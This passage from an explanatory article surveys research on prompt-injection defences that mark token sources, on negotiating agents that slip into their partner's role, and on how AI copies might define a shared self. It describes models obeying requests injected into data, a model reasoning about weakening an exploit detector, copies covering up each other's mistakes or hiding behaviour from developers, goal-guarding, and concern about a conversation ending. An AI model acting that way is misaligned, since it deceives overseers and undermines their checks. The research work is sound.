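*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked of two instructions more often when the instructions were in different languages, with an average gain of 3 points. A model that tracked roles reliably wouldn't need a cue like language, which comes from the text itself.

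Even a clear internal signal may not lead to the intended choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of incompatible requests, such as answering in plain text or in the data format JSON. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message over the user in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on its activations predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the kind of conflict and how its two sides were phrased. Adding an average of four probe directions to the activations raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on a subset of the conflicts, while adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 16%. Because the probes predict the decision rather than identify the sender, these results show that a model's choice can be detected and changed through its activations,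 but not that the model had identified the source correctly.

### Marking every token

Another remedy is to include the source of the text in the network's input. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Normally the word "add" has the same embedding in a user's request and on a web page, so the model has to tell the two apart using labels elsewhere in the text. Several designs instead attach the source to every token.

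The simplest method is Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds a learned offset to each token's embedding according to the token's source, much as an agent indicator does for a shared network. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which is the same length but perpendicular to the original. The rotation adds no weights to the network.

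Zverev and colleagues compared the designs on six models, using ordinary training examples without misleading requests. Their separation score is high if a model follows an extra request in the instructions but ignores the same request in the data. Rotation raised the score by 12 to 44 points over a model with boundary markers and a written explanation of which part was instructions and which was data. The offset did not consistently raise the score.

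Probes suggest why. With labels in the text, a probe could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens only after several layers. With the offset, the separation was perfect at first but faded to about the same level as with text labels. With rotation, it started perfect and stayed the highest of the three throughout. The model was also almost twice as likely to carry out a request in the data when the researchers gave that request the embeddings of an instruction.

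If a mark fades, a network can receive it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a learned offset at every layer:

x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + s(j, source of token i)

Here x(i, j) is the representation of token i at layer j, and s is that layer's offset for the token's source. Instructions, data and the model's own reply each have their own offset, so the design marks which tokens belong to the model's reply. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the offsets add about 0.4 million weights, or 0.005%.

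The models in this comparison also trained on examples with misleading requests. On simple tests, they almost never obeyed a request in the data, whatever their design. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they did so on the hardest test. This test was more demanding for models trained on preferences, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model | Trained on | Labels in text | Offset at input | Offset at every layer |
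|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | example answers | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | preferences | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | example answers | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | preferences | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | example answers | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | preferences | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Repeating the mark at every layer worked best in every comparison. The offset at the input, which had not helped consistently in Zverev and colleagues' experiments, beat text labels in the two larger models. This may be because training on conflicts taught these models to use the mark.

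Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and let the source control what the network looks at. They label each token as coming from the operator, the model itself, the user or an untrusted source. The score that determines how much token i attends to token j becomes

a(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + B(source of i, source of j)

The first term is the usual match between the contents of the two tokens, where q and k are lists of d numbers that the network computes from them. The second term, B, depends only on the tokens' sources. It starts out strongly negative when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones. A value of −5 would divide the attention weight by about 148 relative to the other tokens.

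With the full design, four models obeyed untrusted requests in at most 0.7% of cases across four test sets. Switching off B while keeping the source embeddings raised the rate to between 8% and 98%. This shows that the trained networks depended on B. Embeddings alone might still work, because a network trained without B might have learned to use them better.

The design also has a serious drawback for an agent summarising a page, because it suppresses everything from an untrusted source, including the facts the agent needs. In the training data, only the inserted request was labelled untrusted, while the text around it counted as trusted. Software that fetches a real web page can identify the page's source, but not which sentences to mark. Zhang and colleagues suggest finer-grained labels or weaker suppression combined with a separate detector.

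Zverev and colleagues, like Kariyappa and Suh, tested their designs only on single exchanges in which the data never contained a legitimate instruction. In longer jobs, a user may tell the agent to follow the steps in a document. Those steps then become part of the agent's own task, even though the document's source hasn't changed, so a permanent "data" mark would mislead the agent about what to do.

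## What happens to an agent's own task among other agents or copies of itself?

An agent may have good reason to follow the steps in a document, but in a negotiation it has to keep its own task separate from its partner's, even while discussing both. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found in *Echoing* that language-model agents often fail to do this. In echoing, an agent drops its assigned role and takes on its partner's.

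### A customer that talks like a hotel

Researchers at the software company Salesforce paired language models as customer and seller to book hotel rooms, trade cars or arrange industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private scoring rule, and saw nothing of its partner except its messages.

The scoring rules made the goals partly opposed. In the sample instructions for the hotel task, the customer has a budget of $150 a night and gains a point for every dollar under it or loses one for every dollar over. Wi-Fi is worth 5 points, and breakfast and late checkout are worth 3 each. The hotel gets 10 points for a booking, 1 for each extra it sells and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit. A lower price helps the customer at the hotel's expense, but both can gain if the hotel adds breakfast for $2.

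In one conversation, GPT-4o played the hotel and Gemini 2.5 Flash the customer. The hotel offered to add late checkout for $20, which brought the price to $160. The customer said it had saved the offer, told the hotel "you'll be getting Room 103", and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel then booked the room.

If this customer had the sample instructions, it made a bad deal. A $140 room with Wi-Fi scores 10 + 5 = 15 points, while the same room with late checkout at $160 scores −10 + 5 + 3 = −2. The customer gave up 17 points, and the hotel gained 3 at most. But a weak negotiator might have accepted the same offer without sounding like a hotel, so the example doesn't show that echoing caused the loss.

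### How the researchers counted echoing

Shekkizhar and colleagues tested 22 customers against three sellers, for 66 pairings, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate customer. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, including those for a fourth task, a medical check-up with a doctor and a patient. GPT-4o then read the transcripts and judged whether either agent had adopted language, views or aims that belonged to its partner's role. If so, it identified the agent and the message where this began.

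The judge read only conversations that ended successfully, which were 93.2% of the total. A developer who checked only for completed deals would therefore have missed every case of echoing in the study. The selection also means the results can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail.

To check the judge, AI researchers reviewed a sample of transcripts without seeing its verdicts, and they agreed with it 91.1% of the time. The paper gives the sample as 150 conversations, but its percentages exactly match a sample of 90, in which the reviewers confirmed 39 of the 45 conversations the judge had flagged and found echoing in 2 of the 45 it had cleared.

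Other models were readier to see echoing. On a common set of conversations, GPT-4o flagged 28%, while three other judges flagged between 38% and 46%. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that their rates may be too low. The human review points the other way. If the judge flags 28% of conversations and makes errors at the rates the reviewers found, the true share is about

0.28 × 39/45 + 0.72 × 2/45 = 0.27

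So GPT-4o's total was probably about right and the other judges overcounted, though this estimate depends on only two missed cases.

### Which models echoed, and when

The rate ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in each of the three customer–seller tasks, and GPT-5 in 2–10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply orders. The two smaller open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had low rates of 11.5% and 9.1%, so model size doesn't explain the differences.

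Reasoning had helped models withstand a history full of wrong sums, but it barely reduced echoing. Models that reasoned first echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and the rate was about 33% at low, medium and high effort. The written reasoning rarely included a check of whether a reply suited the model's role.

Some of the echoing might come from unclear instructions. The shortest version of the instructions told the model "You are a customer agent", which could also describe someone who works in customer service. The most explicit version ruled out this reading by telling the model that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's business. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least 64% of conversations with every version.

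On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, and many conversations ended before turn 10. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a model's attention to its instructions fades as the conversation grows. But the agents also close the deal in late turns, which calls for phrases sellers usually say, such as a booking confirmation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by prolonging the haggling while keeping the agents far from a deal.

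### Taking on the voice without the goal

The echoing rate does not measure how often agents took over their partner's task, because the judge counted changes of language as well as changes of aims. One customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, echoed the hotel after they had agreed on $140 for a room, so the echo did not affect the price. When the hotel confirmed the booking, the customer sent back a similar confirmation, adding that "we" looked forward to welcoming Mr. Smith, the guest it had just booked for.

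In a car sale, the dealer asked $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a backup camera. The customer, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied in a salesman's voice that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer accepted this total, which was $1,000 below the asking price, so the agent got what a customer wants even though it spoke as the dealer.

In a more extreme case, OpenAI's o3 took over its partner's task during a supply order. It was supposed to buy battery cells, but it sent the supplier a formal proposal to sell 100,000 of them for $320,000.

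Shekkizhar and colleagues report that deals varied widely in value even within a single set-up. They don't compare the deals of customers that echoed with those of customers that didn't, so it is unclear how much echoing worsens deals for the people these agents represent.

### Why customers echo more than sellers

Agents playing customers did most of the echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues think this is because developers train models mainly to serve people. A model has a lot of practice as a booking agent or a sales assistant and little as a customer. This explanation fits Naous and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o often failed to stay in a user's role.

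The difference between customers and sellers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two roles used different sets of models. The sellers were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the paper describes as low-echoing, while the customers included Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparing the same model in both roles would be fairer.

The medical check-up also fits the explanation poorly. An assistant has as little practice at being a patient as at being a customer, yet most models never echoed in this task. GPT-5 echoed in 2% of conversations and the Gemini models in 15–18%. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that a doctor's clear authority helps keep the roles apart. Authority can't fully explain the results either, because the smaller Llama model echoed in 30% of check-ups, more than twice its rate as a customer.

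The customer in the hotel conversation may have mistaken the hotel for its user, rather than mistaking itself for the hotel. A chat model normally works for whoever writes under the user label, and an agent's partner usually appears under that label too. The customer had a tool for saving offers, and it told the hotel that it had saved the offer "for you", as an assistant would tell its client. Another customer may have made the same mistake, since it noted in its private reasoning that "the user" wouldn't care about its score. An experimenter could test this explanation by delivering the partner's messages as tool results. If echoing became rarer, confusion about whom the agent works for would be part of the cause.

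After an agent writes one line in the wrong role, it may treat that line as evidence that the role is its own and stay in it. A human customer-service worker would probably ask what was going on, but the hotel and dealer agents carried on with the sale.

### Restating the role

The most successful remedy required the agent to write a short description of its role alongside every message. The software passed only the message to the partner. With this format, GPT and Claude Sonnet models echoed in about 9% of conversations. This average excludes the Gemini models, which couldn't combine the format with their tools. One of them echoed more than any other model, so the 9% can't be compared directly with the 33% for reasoning models.

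Another remedy was to add the agent's role description to the end of its own latest message every few turns. This backfired when the agents began to copy the reminder into their replies. One customer agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, offered help with the upcoming visit, and then printed the line saying that it was a customer agent. The reminder came after the agent had slipped out of its role, and it was inside an assistant message, which models tend to imitate. The two-field format may work better because it puts the role just before the message, but the researchers did not test the order separately.

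One line naming a public role was enough for the copies that used Theory of Scene, but they couldn't exchange messages. In a negotiation, every message from the partner is an example of how the other role talks.

Developers have released newer models since the echoing study, and these may echo more or less often. More broadly, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents can work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals.

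### One agent or seventeen?

A customer's agent and a hotel's agent work for different people, so their tasks are clearly separate. When agents are copies of one model, it is less clear what counts as an agent's own task. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, opens with an imagined AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to optimise a network. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own input. The example involves one agent if we count by model, but seventeen if we count by instance.

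*How to Count AIs* proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires instead. The seventeen instances come close to being one agent if they share what they learn and all want the whole network to run faster, but they are seventeen agents if each tries to speed up its own section at the others' expense. By the same standard, the two block-fetching robots are two agents because they have different errands, even if they run identical weights.

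The standard is hard to apply because an observer has to infer goals from behaviour. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. An agent can also change gradually as its developer updates the weights and edits the instructions.

*The Pando Problem* takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Cutting down one tree leaves the others standing, so each is an individual in one sense, but in another sense the whole grove is a single organism. The essay lists several things that "an AI" could similarly refer to:

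- a single conversation, with whatever personality develops in it
- the model, meaning every conversation that runs on the same weights
- the model family, which keeps its name and roughly its character through updates
- the character, which developers could probably recreate by fine-tuning a different model
- a loose collective of similar models from different developers

An agent's own task depends on whether it acts for its own conversation, a shared project, or all copies of itself. Suppose one copy of a model writes a program and another copy reviews it. If the reviewer acts only for its own conversation, it reports every bug because that is its assignment. If it acts for the shared project, it does the same because fixing the bugs will improve the program. But if it acts to get good scores for all copies, it may cover up the writer's mistakes. A "shared goal" can mean either a shared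 result or the sum of the copies' scores, and in this case the two meanings call for opposite actions.

This bears on safety plans in which AI systems check one another. *The Pando Problem* argues that such plans often borrow from game theory, whose predictions depend on who the players are. It illustrates this by asking readers to fence one hand against the other, with a toothpick in each. A real fight is hard to have, because whatever guides one hand knows too much about what the other will do.

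The comparison only partly fits copies of a model. Both hands share one brain during the fight, but two instances share only their weights, and neither has access to the other's conversation unless someone passes it on. A copy may be able to predict another's choice, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. But if two instances of one model played the customer and the hotel, the one playing the hotel still wouldn't have access to the customer's budget.

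### My reward or our reward?

Training might determine which boundary a model adopts. A goal is indexical if what it requires depends on who has it. Earning "my reward" is an indexical goal, because two robots that have it want different things even though the same words describe their goals. Getting the red block in the bin is not, since every robot with that goal wants the same thing.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers a model that has come to seek reward for its own sake. It might seek only the reward of its current training episode, or reward for a larger self, such as every instance with the same weights. The essay considers the second case much more dangerous, because the instances would have reason to cooperate and to hide their behaviour from developers.

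Early training may lead a model to treat all its copies as one self, because writers usually refer to an AI system in the singular, by the model's name, and developers try to give it one character in all its conversations. The essay also mentions a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward. When asked to help build a detector for such exploits, it reasoned about how to weaken the detector, even though nobody would use the detector in the current episode. Because of the model's unusual training, this is weak evidence about ordinary models.

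Training in which episodes affect one another pushes towards a narrower self. Suppose a model has cheated on a task, and a separate episode then rewards it for admitting this. An honest answer earns 1 and a cover-up earns 0. If the model admits the trick, the developers remove it, and later instances lose 0.2 in each of 50 episodes. These numbers are made up, but they show the conflict:

Value of a cover-up to the current episode: 0 − 1 = −1

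Value of a cover-up to all episodes: 0 − 1 + 50 × 0.2 = 9

A model that cares about all episodes covers up the trick and scores 0, so training makes this behaviour less likely. The model may come to care only about the current episode, or it may learn to answer honestly for now so that training leaves its wider goal intact ("goal-guarding" in the essay). Something similar could happen when several instances write code together and each is rewarded only for its own part, since time spent helping another instance lowers its own score.

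For reward-seeking models in the near future, the essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that they care only about the current episode, 25% that they have a wider goal with goal-guarding, and 20% that they have a wider goal without it. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment with the result stated in its title. This result fits the idea that rewarding copies separately makes them act separately, but favouring a decision theory is different from having an indexical goal.

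### Sub-agents and summaries

In an online comment on arguments that models will develop indexical goals, Alex Meinke finds the argument from multi-agent training plausible but describes other training that could have the opposite effect. An agent with a long job may give parts of it to copies of itself, called sub-agents. When its conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the software may replace the conversation with a summary and let the model continue from there, which is called compaction. In both cases, the job goes better if the instances work towards the same end, so each has a reason to identify with the others. Meinke expects that developers currently do much more training with sub-agents and compaction than training that sets agents against each other.

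These two pressures conflict less than they seem to, because one episode can include many instances. Suppose a job runs through five stretches of conversation and two sub-agents, and earns a single reward at the end. An agent that cares only about the current episode then has reason to help all seven instances, but no reason to help a copy working for another user. Training of this kind could lead an agent to treat the work of all instances that share its reward as its own, a scope wider than one conversation but narrower than every copy of the model.

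There is little direct evidence of where current models draw the boundary of the self. The model that tried to weaken the detector seemed to care about future instances. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single instance. Gorbachev, in *Compound Agents Agenda*, notes that most of an agent's capabilities lie in its weights, but thinks it is far from clear what makes up the agent's self.

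Even a cooperative sub-agent may care only about its own reward. Suppose helping another sub-agent lowers the score on its own part of the job by 0.2 and raises the score on the other's part by 0.5. If each is rewarded only for its own part, the helper loses 0.2. If both receive the total as their reward, the helper gains 0.3, and a sub-agent trained this way will learn to help whether it cares about the project or only about its own reward. As with the agent that followed an expert bot, a high score doesn't show which goal the sub-agent has learned. An experimenter could tell a trained sub-agent that only its own part will count from now on. If it believes this and stops helping, it was probably working for its own reward. If it continues, it may care about the project or just have a habit of helping. The experimenter could test for a habit by making the help useless to the project and seeing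 whether the sub-agent still helps.
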